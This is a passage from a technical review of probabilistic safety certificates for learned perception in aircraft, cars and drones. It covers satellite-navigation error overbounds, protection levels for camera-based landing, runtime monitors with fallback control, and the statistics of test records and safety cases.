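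B(x) ≥ F(x) wherever F(x) ≤ ½, and B(x) ≤ F(x) wherever F(x) > ½

The bound then has at least as much probability as the real distribution beyond every point in either tail.

The receiver needs a bound on the sum of the errors, and the condition alone does not provide one. Suppose one distance error is always 10 metres and another always 2 metres, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Their sum is 8 or 12 metres in size, so it is always at least 8. Replacing the 2 metres with 3 metres satisfies the condition, but the sum is then 7 or 13 metres and reaches 8 only half the time, because the 3-metre error cancels more of the 10 metres when the signs differ.

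Asymmetric errors cause a different problem, because they can have a nonzero average that accumulates when they are added. If an error is equally likely to be −3 or +1 metres, a bound equally likely to be −3 or +3 metres satisfies the condition. But the real error averages −1 metre, while the bound averages zero. The sum of eight independent errors is therefore −16 metres or lower with probability 14.5%, compared with 3.5% under the bound.

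DeCleene proved that neither problem arises if the errors are independent and both the real distribution and the bound are symmetric, with a single peak and a mean of zero. Under these conditions, if the bounds on the separate errors are valid, the bound on their sum is too.

### Heavy tails and inflated bounds

A normal bound must be much wider than the data to cover heavy tails. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors*, give the example of an error that is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 metre in 90% of cases and 10 metres in the rest. Half of these errors are smaller than 0.75 metres. The narrowest normal overbound they found has a standard deviation of 8.72 metres, which would put half of the errors beyond 5.9 metres.

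Navigation engineers call such a mixture heavy-tailed because large errors are more common than a normal distribution fitted to its centre would predict. By the stricter definition used so far, it is light-tailed, since both of its parts are normal. If errors follow a true power law, inflating the standard deviation of a normal bound can cover them only down to some chosen probability. For the camera with Student-t errors in the previous section, covering the one-in-a-million over-estimate would mean raising the standard deviation from 10 centimetres to about 1.3 metres.

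Error bounds that are too wide make satellite-guided approaches unavailable. In worldwide simulations of receivers using both GPS and Galileo, Yan and colleagues found that Gaussian bounds pushed vertical protection levels above 60 metres, when the limit is 35 metres. Non-Gaussian bounds kept them below 40 metres and allowed normal operation in over 92% of cases.

Li and colleagues use a Cauchy distribution for the centre of the bound and a normal distribution for the tails. The Cauchy distribution has a narrow peak, but its tail probability falls only in proportion to 1/x, so sums of Cauchy errors would give enormous protection levels. In the example, the bound follows a Cauchy curve out to 12.8 metres and a normal curve beyond 22.6 metres. Between those distances, the bound's density is constant, which preserves the single peak that DeCleene's proof requires. The new bound lowers the protection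 level because it no longer models every satellite's ordinary error as several metres.

In a simulated day with these symmetric errors, vertical protection levels were on average 15% lower than with a single normal bound, at a permitted risk of one in a billion. Neither bound fully covers the distribution it was designed for, though the comparison between them is still fair. Both use a normal tail with a standard deviation of 8.72 metres. Beyond about 37 metres, this tail has less probability than the mixture, whose wider part has a standard deviation of 10 metres. At 50 metres, its probability is too low by a factor of about six, probably because the fit used a finite sample with few or no errors that large.

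Real errors are seldom symmetric, so engineers use a pair of distributions, one shifted to the left of the real errors and one to the right. The pair still bounds the sum of independent errors, even if the errors are asymmetric or have more than one peak, but the shifts add up too. Li and colleagues built a paired version of their bound from an hour of measurements in Hong Kong. It gave vertical protection levels 21.1% lower on average than those from NavDEN, an earlier method, and 47.7% lower than those from the widely used two-step Gaussian overbound.

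All three bounds covered the vertical error at each of 2,887 moments, but the largest error was only 2.89 metres, and the data came from the same hour as the bounds. The distribution was based on 4,562 errors, so its shape at a probability of one in a billion is an extrapolation. Part of the gain comes from using a narrower normal tail in that region, with a standard deviation of 1.71 metres instead of 3.54. Li and colleagues conclude that the method lowers protection levels "without compromising integrity", but one hour of data cannot establish this.

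The new bounds also have more parameters than satellites can easily broadcast, and existing receivers are designed for normal-distribution bounds. *Safe Two-Component Gaussian Mixture Reduction for Linear Error Propagation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related computing problem. If each of 12 errors is a mixture of three normal distributions, their sum can have 531,441 parts. After each addition, the method replaces the running total with a mixture of two normal distributions, which the paper proves is still an overbound. The method takes the original mixtures as given, so it does not help establish the tails of the original errors.

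### What an overbound leaves out

An overbound describes errors while the equipment works as designed. It doesn't cover hardware faults, which engineers budget for separately. In the allocation that Thys and colleagues use, half of the 2 × 10⁻⁷ budget covers ordinary errors and half covers faulty satellite signals or corrupted data from the ground. Failures of the aircraft's own equipment have a separate budget of 10⁻⁷, which manufacturers must show they meet.

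For signal faults, engineers list the combinations of satellites that could fail and give each a probability based on monitoring records. In receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), the receiver looks for faults by comparing redundant measurements. It fits a position to all of them and computes the residual, the disagreement that remains. Older versions of RAIM allowed for only one faulty satellite at a time, but *Jackknife ARAIM* (Yan et al.) cites a case from 2002 in which an erroneous correction gave several GPS satellites errors of up to 16 metres over several days.

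Even without faults, the overbounding proofs rely on some assumptions that engineers cannot verify. Inside GNSS says that independence between satellites is "virtually never true", because their signals pass through the same atmosphere and reflect off the same surroundings. It also says that bounds based on the normal distribution are very optimistic about errors too rare to appear in the data. Errors can also persist over time. *Overbounding GNSS INS Integration with Unknown Gauss Markov Error Parameters* (2020) notes that bounds built for single moments in time may fail when a filter combines correlated measurements from many moments. Certified systems therefore depend on engineering judgement and operating experience as well as the proofs.

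### Checking a camera against the runway

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* adapts the residual check to a neural network that finds the four corners of a runway in an image. The network also predicts a standard deviation for each coordinate. The software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the corners, calculates where the corners should appear from that pose, and divides the difference between each detected and calculated coordinate by its predicted standard deviation. If the errors are normal and independent, the sum of the squares follows a known distribution, and an unusually large sum indicates a fault. The four corners give eight coordinates, and position and orientation account for six unknowns, so only two degrees of freedom remain for detecting an inconsistency.

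The networks were trained on 10,093 images and tested on 1,261, where their average errors were 0.5 to 0.8 pixels. The predicted standard deviations were slightly too small, and the paper suggests increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use. The check was tested by moving the far end of the runway by 184 metres in every set of predictions, which produced residuals clearly separate from the normal ones.

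This is good evidence that the check detects one gross mistake. The 20% increase resembles an inflated overbound, but 1,261 images can justify it only for fairly common errors. The paper also notes that the check weakens as errors in different corners become more correlated, and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated errors. For example, if the network finds a parallel runway of the same size, all four corners fit perfectly and the position is wrong by the distance between the runways.

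The 2025 system had no protection level. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, supply one for each direction:

protection level = gλ + kσ

Here kσ covers ordinary errors, as 5.33σ did for the satellites, and gλ covers undetected faults. The value λ is the residual, in standard deviations, at which the check's probability of missing a fault equals the maximum allowed, and the factor g is the most a fault can shift the position per unit of residual.

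Bruvik and colleagues calculated protection levels for a simulated camera 1 kilometre from a runway, with errors of 1 pixel and a permitted risk of 10⁻⁵. Using the runway's four corners, the protection level along the runway was over 400 metres. Using 30 points along the runway's edges reduced it to less than 26 metres. At 2 kilometres with four corners, knowing the aircraft's orientation from other instruments cut the protection level along the runway from over 700 metres to under 140, and the vertical protection level to about 6 metres. These calculations use simulated normal errors, and they leave tests on real runway images to future work.

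### Fault rates that nobody has measured

Bruvik and colleagues assume that each point is faulty with probability 10⁻⁴, independently of the others. Satellite engineers can base such numbers on historical records, but no comparable record exists for neural networks that locate runway corners. Independence matters as much as the rate, because with four corners the method can cover only one faulty corner at a time. If faults are independent, two or more occur together with probability 6 × 10⁻⁸, negligible against the allowed risk of 10⁻⁵. But if one fault in ten also affects a second corner, the probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, four times the allowed risk. A misplaced runway end, the fault in the 2025 test, always affects two corners. The residual check detected it, but the four-corner protection level does not cover it.

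Thys and colleagues prevent such doubts from affecting the certified satellite system. Their design runs two navigation solutions in parallel, one from satellites and one from cameras, both supported by inertial sensors and an altimeter. The aircraft uses the camera solution only when satellite service is lost. If a single solution combined all the sensors, camera failures would take up part of the satellites' risk budget, and the requirements on the satellites would be tighter.

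The camera solution has its own budget of 2 × 10⁻⁷, of which 4 × 10⁻⁸ is for ordinary errors. That leaves 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ for vision failures, although the article prints 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. At the assumed failure rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per approach, the monitor can miss at most one failure in 1,000. If the true rate were one in 100, it could miss only about one in 60,000. Confirming the assumed rate with 95% confidence would take nearly 19,000 representative approaches without a failure, and those approaches might no longer count as evidence if the network were retrained.

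Thys and colleagues acknowledge that there is little operating experience and that the assumed rate is uncertain. They also treat extreme effects of light as rare values from a normal distribution, which brings back the tail problem that overbounding was meant to solve.

### Errors that depend on the scene

A satellite receiver detects a signal whose exact structure is known in advance, but a camera records whatever is in front of it. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* (2022) describes several resulting failures that are unlike faults in individual satellites. Software can match a feature in the image to the wrong landmark, especially where patterns repeat. The position calculation can also produce a wrong answer that fits almost as well as the right one. In one simulation, this happened with perfect measurements because the calculation started from a poor initial guess.

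Lighting makes even ordinary errors hard to pool. In the survey's photograph of a chessboard, software visibly misplaced about half of the corners it detected, and corners in shadow had different errors from those near the light. Satellite engineers can group measurements by the satellite's height above the horizon and build a bound for each group. Engineers working with images would have to group them by sun angle, haze, runway markings and anything else that affects the network, and they may not know all of these factors.

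A network's own uncertainty estimate does not remove the need for such groups, because the network can report low uncertainty when it is wrong. Gupta and Gao (2021), in *Data-driven protection levels for camera and 3D map-based safe urban localization*, look for disagreement as Yun and Azizan's ensemble does, but they use a single network. The network compares a camera image with a three-dimensional map from several assumed positions near the first estimate, and the protection level widens when the answers disagree. This comparison cannot reveal an error that is the same from every assumed position.

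Measuring how long visual errors last requires continuous recordings, but existing runway datasets are mostly single images. *PASS* (2026) is a simulator that generates whole approaches with synchronised images, motion data and true positions. Researchers can use it to study errors that persist from one image to the next, but fault rates for certification will still have to come from real flights.

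## Noticing that the bound has failed and acting on it

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether a certificate's assumptions still seem to hold. The residual check in a satellite receiver is one example, and it works because the receiver usually has more signals than it needs. Cars and robots seldom have such well-understood spare measurements, so their monitors rely on weaker evidence.

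A monitor cannot simply compare the error with ε, because it cannot measure the error directly. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues illustrate this in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* with an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. Its safety proof assumes that |D_T − D_O| ≤ ε, where D_T is the true distance to an obstacle and D_O is the distance that the vehicle's software reports. The vehicle needs the software because it does not know D_T, so it can only estimate from other signals how likely the assumption is to hold.

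### What monitors measure

One such signal is disagreement between networks. For example, Yun and Azizan's adaptive margin can widen when five networks give different answers to the same scan. Comparing their answers doesn't reveal mistakes that all five share. A single network's confidence score is no substitute for this comparison, because a network can be wrong with high confidence, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) points out.

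Other monitors measure how unfamiliar an input is. An autoencoder, for example, is a network trained to compress and rebuild its training images. It usually rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a poor reconstruction suggests that an image is unlike the training data. But a perception network may read its first snowy runway correctly and misjudge a familiar road on a clear day. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, found that very good results at spotting unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety and do not show which monitor is best at catching errors. They recommend judging monitors by the wrong predictions they catch. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies this distinction between unfamiliar images and wrong predictions to landing by camera.

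Monitors can also check consistency between sensors or over time. If the camera's estimate of the gap grows by 3 metres between two images while radar shows the gap shrinking, at least one of them is wrong. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) distinguishes detecting that there is a fault from identifying what is at fault. Detection is enough if the car will stop, but continuing on radar alone requires identifying the camera as the faulty sensor.

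### Fallback-safe control

An alarm helps only if the machine can still do something safe. A drone that loses its vision above a busy road, for example, cannot safely land there. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) therefore designed the monitor and the controller together in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*.

The method starts with an error bound for normal conditions. For a simulated aircraft taxiing by camera, the bound was 1.3 metres in sideways position and 7 degrees in heading. The designers also choose a recovery set, a set of states in which the machine can stay safe without learned perception, using only measurements that remain reliable. The aircraft is in its recovery set when it is stopped, and the drone is in its own when it has landed somewhere other than the road.

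At every time step, the controller computes a nominal plan for the task and a fallback plan that uses only the reliable measurements. The fallback plan must reach the recovery set safely for every error and disturbance within the assumed limits. Both plans must begin with the same action. If the monitor raises an alarm after that action, the machine has already taken the first step of a fallback plan computed while perception was still good, and it can carry out the rest.

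In one simulation, a drone had to cross an unsafe strip of ground. It slowed down before the strip and crossed only once it had a fallback plan that reached the far side. A comparison controller, which looked for a fallback only after its vision had failed, came down on the strip.

To calibrate the monitor, Sinha and colleagues record runs in which they know the true state. From each run where perception fails, they keep the anomaly score at the first moment the error exceeds the bound. They ignore later moments because the machine should have switched to the fallback by then. Keeping one score per run also avoids treating near-identical images as separate cases. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm when the current score exceeds the lowest few recorded scores, which means the lowest five for 99 recorded failures and a chosen miss rate δ of 5%. If new failures resemble the recorded ones,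 the monitor misses at most 5% of them.

The theorem for the whole system is slightly looser:

Pr(safe throughout the run) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − TV

Here n is the number of recorded failures, and TV is the total variation distance between the recorded failures and those that occur in use. TV is zero if the mix of environments stays the same and the designers collected the data with the same controller, using the true error to trigger the fallback. Otherwise its value is unknown. The theorem also requires exact fallback measurements at all times, disturbances within a known limit and a feasible plan at the start. It does not require a good anomaly score, since a poor one only causes more false alarms.

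In the taxiing test, the network had learned from 40,000 images of clear mornings, but the weather could worsen during a run. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline and braked as its fallback. Sinha and colleagues used an autoencoder for the anomaly score, calibrated it on 100 runs and tested it on 900. With a total permitted risk of 10%, no run broke the limits. More than 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. False alarms were close to zero for permitted risks down to 5%. However, the method cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, so a passing shower would end the trip.

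The response must also come in time. In the braking example, a car at its resting gap of 2.5 metres broke its specification after two bad images, so a monitor that takes half a second to produce a result would be too late. Sinha and other colleagues designed AESOP, a 2024 system, to handle such delays. According to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a fast scorer in AESOP flags anomalies and a slower model then selects the fallback, while the controller keeps the fallback options available. AESOP reached the recovery region in every test scenario, far more often than a planner that did not account for the delay.

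### Acting on the riskiest state

Stopping is drastic, and sometimes a machine can continue more cautiously instead. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, by Miao, Darir and Mitra, describes a method that acts on the riskiest state consistent with the perception output. To infer the possible states, Miao and colleagues trained a Bayesian neural network, whose answers vary from one query to the next, on 5,000 examples from three hours of simulated driving. Their measure of risk rises as the car nears the vehicle ahead or the lane edge, or as its heading departs from the lane's. The proof requires that any action safe for a riskier state is also safe for a less risky one. This assumption is reasonable for braking behind a car but fails when an obstacle could be on either side.

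The tests covered 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception all 54 were safe, but with learned perception only the nine in clear weather were. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, but trips took 2.8% longer on average.

On test data, the inferred set contained the true state only 91.2% of the time. Violations of the learned contract may explain the 12 failures, but at that rate they probably also occurred in many of the runs that ended safely. The choice of controller also seems to matter, since nine of the 12 failures involved one steering method and another method had none.

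*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* uses a shield that tracks all the probability assignments over states that fit the observations so far, and permits an action only if it is acceptable under every one. This approach does not require identifying a riskiest state. It is more general but requires a lot of computation, and the version with a guarantee does not scale to the largest models tested.

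### Adjusting the bound after each error

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, changes the error bound during operation. It replaces the fixed miscoverage level α of ordinary conformal prediction with a working value αₜ and updates it after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 10% and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.045, which widens the bound, and each success raises it by 0.005. Nine successes offset one miss, so over time about one error in ten exceeds the bound. This holds for any sequence of errors, including heavy-tailed or dependent ones.

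The guarantee covers only the long-run average miss rate. If αₜ starts at 10%, the theorem puts the miss rate within 1.9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps, but after 100 steps it allows a rate as high as 29%. Misses can also cluster. After about 180 successes in a row, αₜ approaches 1 and the bound can shrink to zero. If low sun then causes a constant error of 3 metres, the error exceeds the bound in about 20 consecutive images before the bound grows enough to cover it. In the braking example, 17 were enough for a collision.

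The update also requires the true error after each step. A weather forecaster learns it the next day, but a car may never learn the true gap. The filter in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) instead predicts a learned safety score for the next state, then compares the prediction with the score computed from the next image. When the prediction is too uncertain, the filter switches to a learned backup policy. Both scores come from the same learned model, so if that model consistently overrates safety, the filter may never register an error. Huriot and colleagues describe their guarantee as soft and do not claim that the backup policy is safe.

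In tests of the filter on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles, an average of 287 out of 1,000 steps were unsafe without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 20 with the adaptive one at α = 10%. The car reached 5.9 goals without a filter, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the adaptive one. The learned score also determined which steps counted as unsafe, so the unsafe-step figures are not collision counts.

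### Filtering under degraded satellite signals

A system that can bound its current error has to decide where to apply the bound. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares two places to apply it for small delivery aircraft. A learned policy tells each aircraft to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. The policy was trained on accurate satellite positions, but buildings and deliberate interference can distort the positions it receives. In the simulation, an adversary could shift each coordinate by up to 60R metres and each speed by up to 2R metres per second, where the severity R ranges from 0 to 1.

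Both filters assume a maximum severity and compute the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the reported positions. The action filter checks the policy's choice against a barrier condition in that situation and overrides the choice if it fails. The observation filter gives the policy that situation as input and lets it choose the action.

The action filter made almost no difference. With an assumed severity of 0.7, the observation filter reduced near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 metres of each other, from 0.24 to 0.02 per simulated episode, averaged over severities. Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to planning ahead, since the barrier condition covers only the next second and its overrides disrupt longer manoeuvres the policy has learned.

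When there was no degradation, the observation filter raised near collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode, because the policy was reacting to dangers that did not exist. A filter set for a severity of 0.1 gave little protection once the true severity reached 0.25.

Zongo and Wei note that only the action filter offers a formal certificate. Near collisions continued even though the filter almost always found an action that met its condition, so the certificate's other conditions evidently did not always hold. For example, its prediction assumes that the other aircraft keeps its speed, but that aircraft is running its own policy and may change speed.

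### Combining several monitors

A certificate usually depends on several assumptions, some of which matter only in certain situations. For example, if an underwater vehicle detects no obstacle, its safety proof does not need accurate obstacle distances. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) combine monitors for separate assumptions. They first prove safety under explicit assumptions and write a logical formula for which combinations of them are sufficient. They then build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it, so that assumptions given 90% confidence hold about 90% of the time. Finally, they combine the monitors' confidences according to the formula.

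If the proof needs two independent assumptions, the combined confidence is the product of the confidence in each, so 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.81. If each monitor's confidence may be miscalibrated by up to 0.05, the guaranteed combined confidence falls to 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72.

Assumptions about one sensor often fail together, since a single blurry sonar image can cause both a missed obstacle and a wrong distance. If two assumptions with confidence 0.9 always fail together, both hold with probability 0.9, so multiplying their confidences to get 0.81 is too cautious. But when the proof needs only one of two redundant sensors to work, assuming independence makes the monitor overconfident. If each sensor has confidence 0.9, the monitor reports 0.99, but if the sensors always fail together, the true figure is 0.9 and the risk is ten times what the monitor reports.

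Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car climbing a hill and a simulated underwater vehicle following a pipe. They measured how often a monitor gives a safe moment a higher confidence than an unsafe one, where guessing scores 0.5. The product scored 0.78 for the car, compared with 0.70 and 0.67 for the separate monitors, and 0.82 for the underwater vehicle, compared with 0.80 and 0.66. When they tuned the car's monitors to be more cautious, one became less cautious in its most confident predictions, where a missed alarm is most likely. They suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning instead of a final verdict.

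### Missed alarms and false alarms

Raising a monitor's alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 drives and the error bound fails in 100 of them. At a low threshold, the monitor catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 2% of normal drives, while at a higher threshold it catches 80% and raises a false alarm in 0.2%. Suppose also that one in ten missed failures causes a crash, and that every alarm triggers an abrupt stop, which has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a crash. The table compares this fleet with one whose bound fails in one drive in 10,000.

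| | No monitor | Sensitive monitor | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound fails in 100 drives: missed failures | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 0 | 198 | 20 |
| Expected crashes | 10 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Bound fails in 1 drive: missed failures | 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| False alarms | 0 | 200 | 20 |
| Expected crashes | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The sensitive monitor works best when failures are common, but it doubles the number of crashes when they are rare. The observation filter had the same problem with undistorted satellite signals. Designers therefore need to know roughly how often the bound fails before setting the threshold.

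### When the monitor fails too

Most of these monitors are learned components, so one can object that they only replace one unproved error bound with another. The usual reply is that a monitor does not have to be very accurate if it fails at different times from the perception system. If perception exceeds its bound in 1% of drives and the monitor misses a random 5% of those failures, both fail in only one drive in 2,000.

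This arithmetic assumes that the perception system and the monitor fail independently. Suppose half of the perception failures happen in fog, where the monitor misses 60% of them because it uses the same camera. Both then fail in about one drive in 300. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found correlated errors between separate networks and concluded that independence cannot be taken for granted, even when the networks use different sources of data. Its experiments did not cover sensors as different as cameras and radar, for which independence may be more plausible. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a shared sensing or timing failure can disable both the monitor and the fallback.

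Sinha and colleagues' calibration handles the objection better because it does not assume independence. It measures the monitor on actual perception failures, so if fog affects both components, the recorded scores reflect that. The objection applies only to failures unlike the recorded ones. But recording enough failures can take a long time. If perception fails in one run in 1,000, collecting 99 failures takes about 99,000 runs. Testers can speed this up by seeking out bad weather, but the guarantee then holds only if the mix of failures they find matches the mix that occurs in use.

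Another option is to make the safety component simple enough to verify. In a Simplex architecture, a verified safety layer guards a more capable but unverified one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) examines what happens when the safety layer also uses learned outputs, which can improve its performance. The safety layer can then no longer count as fault-free, but the original guarantee still holds if those outputs come from functions that fail independently of the function it guards. An obstacle checker does not meet this condition if it takes its input from the obstacle detector it checks.

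## How to report a certificate to the people who rely on it

A fleet operator who buys the car with the camera wants to know how often it will come too close to the vehicle ahead. The proof does not answer this, because it covers only drives in which its assumption holds. Harm can occur while the assumption holds or while it fails, so

P(harm) ≤ P(harm while the assumption holds) + P(assumption fails)

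Suppose the certificate limits the probability of failure to one in a billion when its assumption holds, and the engineers are 99% sure that it holds. The certificate then supports an upper limit of about 1% on the total risk. Tightening the proven limit to one in a trillion would barely change that figure, while raising confidence in the assumption to 99.9% would cut it tenfold.

The inequality treats every failure of the assumption as harm. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the exact version, in which A means that the argument is sound and X is the catastrophe:

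P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A)

In their example, a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. For the car, engineers might know that only one in ten drives with an excessive error brings it too close, which would reduce the 1% to 0.1%. But they would need evidence for that fraction, which depends on how large the errors are and how long they last.

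Ord and colleagues answer the objection that a flaw in an argument could just as well mean the true risk is lower than estimated. That is possible when the estimate is moderate, but when it is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. They also concede that some doubt always remains. A second, independent argument can reduce that doubt, as a road test might reduce doubt about a proof that the car is safe.

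An argument can contain mistakes in its theory, its model or its calculations. A proof checker nearly eliminates calculation mistakes, but it does not correct a model that leaves out something important, such as the rounding errors that broke Murray's certificates.

Both terms must also use the same unit, since a bound that holds for nearly every image can still fail in most drives. A statement that gives risk per drive and coverage per image will mislead anyone who adds the two.

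### What a clean test record supports

P(assumption fails) has to be estimated from data, and the amount of data limits how small a value we can justify. If a failure has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n after n trials without a failure, which medical researchers call the rule of three. A hundred drives without a failure support a limit of 3%, and a limit of one in a million requires about three million such drives.

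The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and about 6.3/n after two, so a team that sees two failures needs roughly twice as many trials as it planned.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 150 of 3,000 clean drives took place at dusk, the limit for dusk is 2%, not the 0.1% for all drives. *CUBICS* (2026) builds this into its reliability model by keeping a separate failure probability for each situation.

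Testing alone can't demonstrate some safety targets. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that automated cars may need a fatality rate of about one in ten billion miles. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 30 billion miles without a death. They propose combining test results with what engineers knew before the test, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states one belief that the prior evidence supports, such as being 90% sure that the failure probability is at most one in ten million. The method then uses whichever probability distribution fitting this belief gives the least confidence after the test.

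For a required limit of one in a million and no failures, their theorem gives 95% confidence after about 830,000 trials, compared with three million under the rule of three. If the assessor starts out only 50% sure, the theorem requires about 3.3 million trials, slightly more than the rule of three. The saving therefore depends on the earlier evidence, which Zhao and colleagues suggest could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

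These calculations assume that trials are independent and that the failure rate stays constant. Similar trials are not independent, and a software update can change the failure rate. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that when trials may be correlated, a record with no failures can justify less confidence than a record with a few. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) helps explain this result. An unreliable system can produce a long clean record if its trials resemble one another, as a thousand trips down the same dry road do. Salako and Zhao also find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in a system gains nothing from testing, because further clean results eventually lower that confidence.

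Testing components separately can make the numbers more manageable. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) considers a car that must stop for stationary objects and may have at most one collision per 100,000 km. Suppose traffic data show fewer than one object per 100 km, and tests show that the car fails to brake for fewer than one object in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives the target. If each figure has 97.5% confidence, the product has at least 95% confidence, because the two chances of being wrong add up to at most 5%.

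A direct road test would take 300,000 km without a collision. Testing the braking figure takes about 3,700 approaches without a failure, but meeting that many objects on the road would mean driving 370,000 km. Staging the approaches avoids that driving, but it works only if the staged objects resemble the real ones. Vaicenavicius and colleagues allow for clusters of errors by not assuming that several chances to see an object make the car less likely to miss it.

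### Confidence in the data, the model and a new environment

A single total doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) instead give three numbers for a camera-based system. As Cleaveland and colleagues did for an obstacle detector, they divide the machine's states into cells and compute a range for the true probability of each output the perception system may give in each cell. Combined with the equations of motion, these ranges define a set of models.

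The number α is the accepted chance that unrepresentative data have left the true system outside this set. A program called a model checker then finds the worst model in the set, which gives β, an upper limit on the probability that a run breaks the specification. The guarantee has one probability inside another:

Pr over datasets [ Pr over runs (run is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α

If the team repeated its data collection many times, the inner statement would be true in at least a fraction 1 − α of the repetitions. Li and colleagues recommend this form for all guarantees that involve chance.

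The number γ is the posterior probability that a new environment lies outside the old set of models. To compute it, the team collects fresh runs in that environment and uses them to update a prior belief about how perception behaves in each cell. If the environment lies inside the old set, β still applies.

In the first case study, a simulated agent had to get within 2 units of a target in at most 100 steps without hitting a barrier. It knew its own position but received noisy estimates of the target's. Peper and colleagues used 576 cells with 200 estimates in each and set α to 5%. The guaranteed probability of success was 69% from the farthest starting point and 84% from the nearest one they list.

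They then ran the agent 1,000 times in each of 14 environments. In the four with unchanged noise, every run succeeded, and 1 − γ was between 0.65 and 0.78. In the ten where they had shifted the estimates, the success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and 1 − γ was zero to four decimal places. The method separated the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts, the cases in which an operator would most need γ, because they could not say for certain whether those environments lay outside the model.

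The second case study used Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimated the car's position from noisy images. With 1,008 cells and 100 images in each, the guaranteed probability of reaching the top within 200 steps was 99.91% from both starting states that the paper lists. In those states the car is already on the final slope, moving at or near top speed, and about three or four steps from the goal, so the figure is weak evidence of performance on the hard part of the task.

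An operator who accepts the prior behind γ can multiply 1 − γ by 1 − β to get a lower limit on the probability that the next run is safe. This calculation doesn't need α, because β applies in the new environment whenever that environment lies inside the set, even if the original one did not. Multiplying 1 − α by 1 − γ does not give an overall confidence, or the probability of anything else, because α is a frequentist probability and γ is a Bayesian one. α describes how often the procedure would go wrong over repeated datasets from a fixed system, whereas γ describes belief about the system given the data, and so depends on the prior.

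That calculation needs the right γ, but the reported values of 1 − γ are medians over the cells. Half the cells have that confidence or less, and the theorem requires all of them to fit at once. If the runs passed through 100 cells and the median was 0.78, the probability that all 100 fit would be at most 0.78⁵⁰, or about four in a million, because the method treats the cells independently. Peper and colleagues say their theorem covers only the most conservative version of the method, and they chose the median because cells with little data make the minimum unstable. The median is useful as a warning that conditions have changed, but a certificate should not report it as the probability that the model is valid.

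The value of α has a similar weakness, because the published algorithm divides α among the possible reports within a cell but not among the cells. With 576 cells and an α of 5%, as many as 29 cells on average could have a wrong range. Dividing α among the cells as well would fix this, but it would widen the ranges and weaken the safety bound.

γ also describes the new environment only as it was during data collection. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) studies monitors that keep testing during operation whether the environment still fits such a set of models.

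### What standards and laws ask for

Car and aircraft makers already have to explain why their products are safe. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. A certificate can be part of that evidence, but the safety case must also justify the certificate's assumptions.

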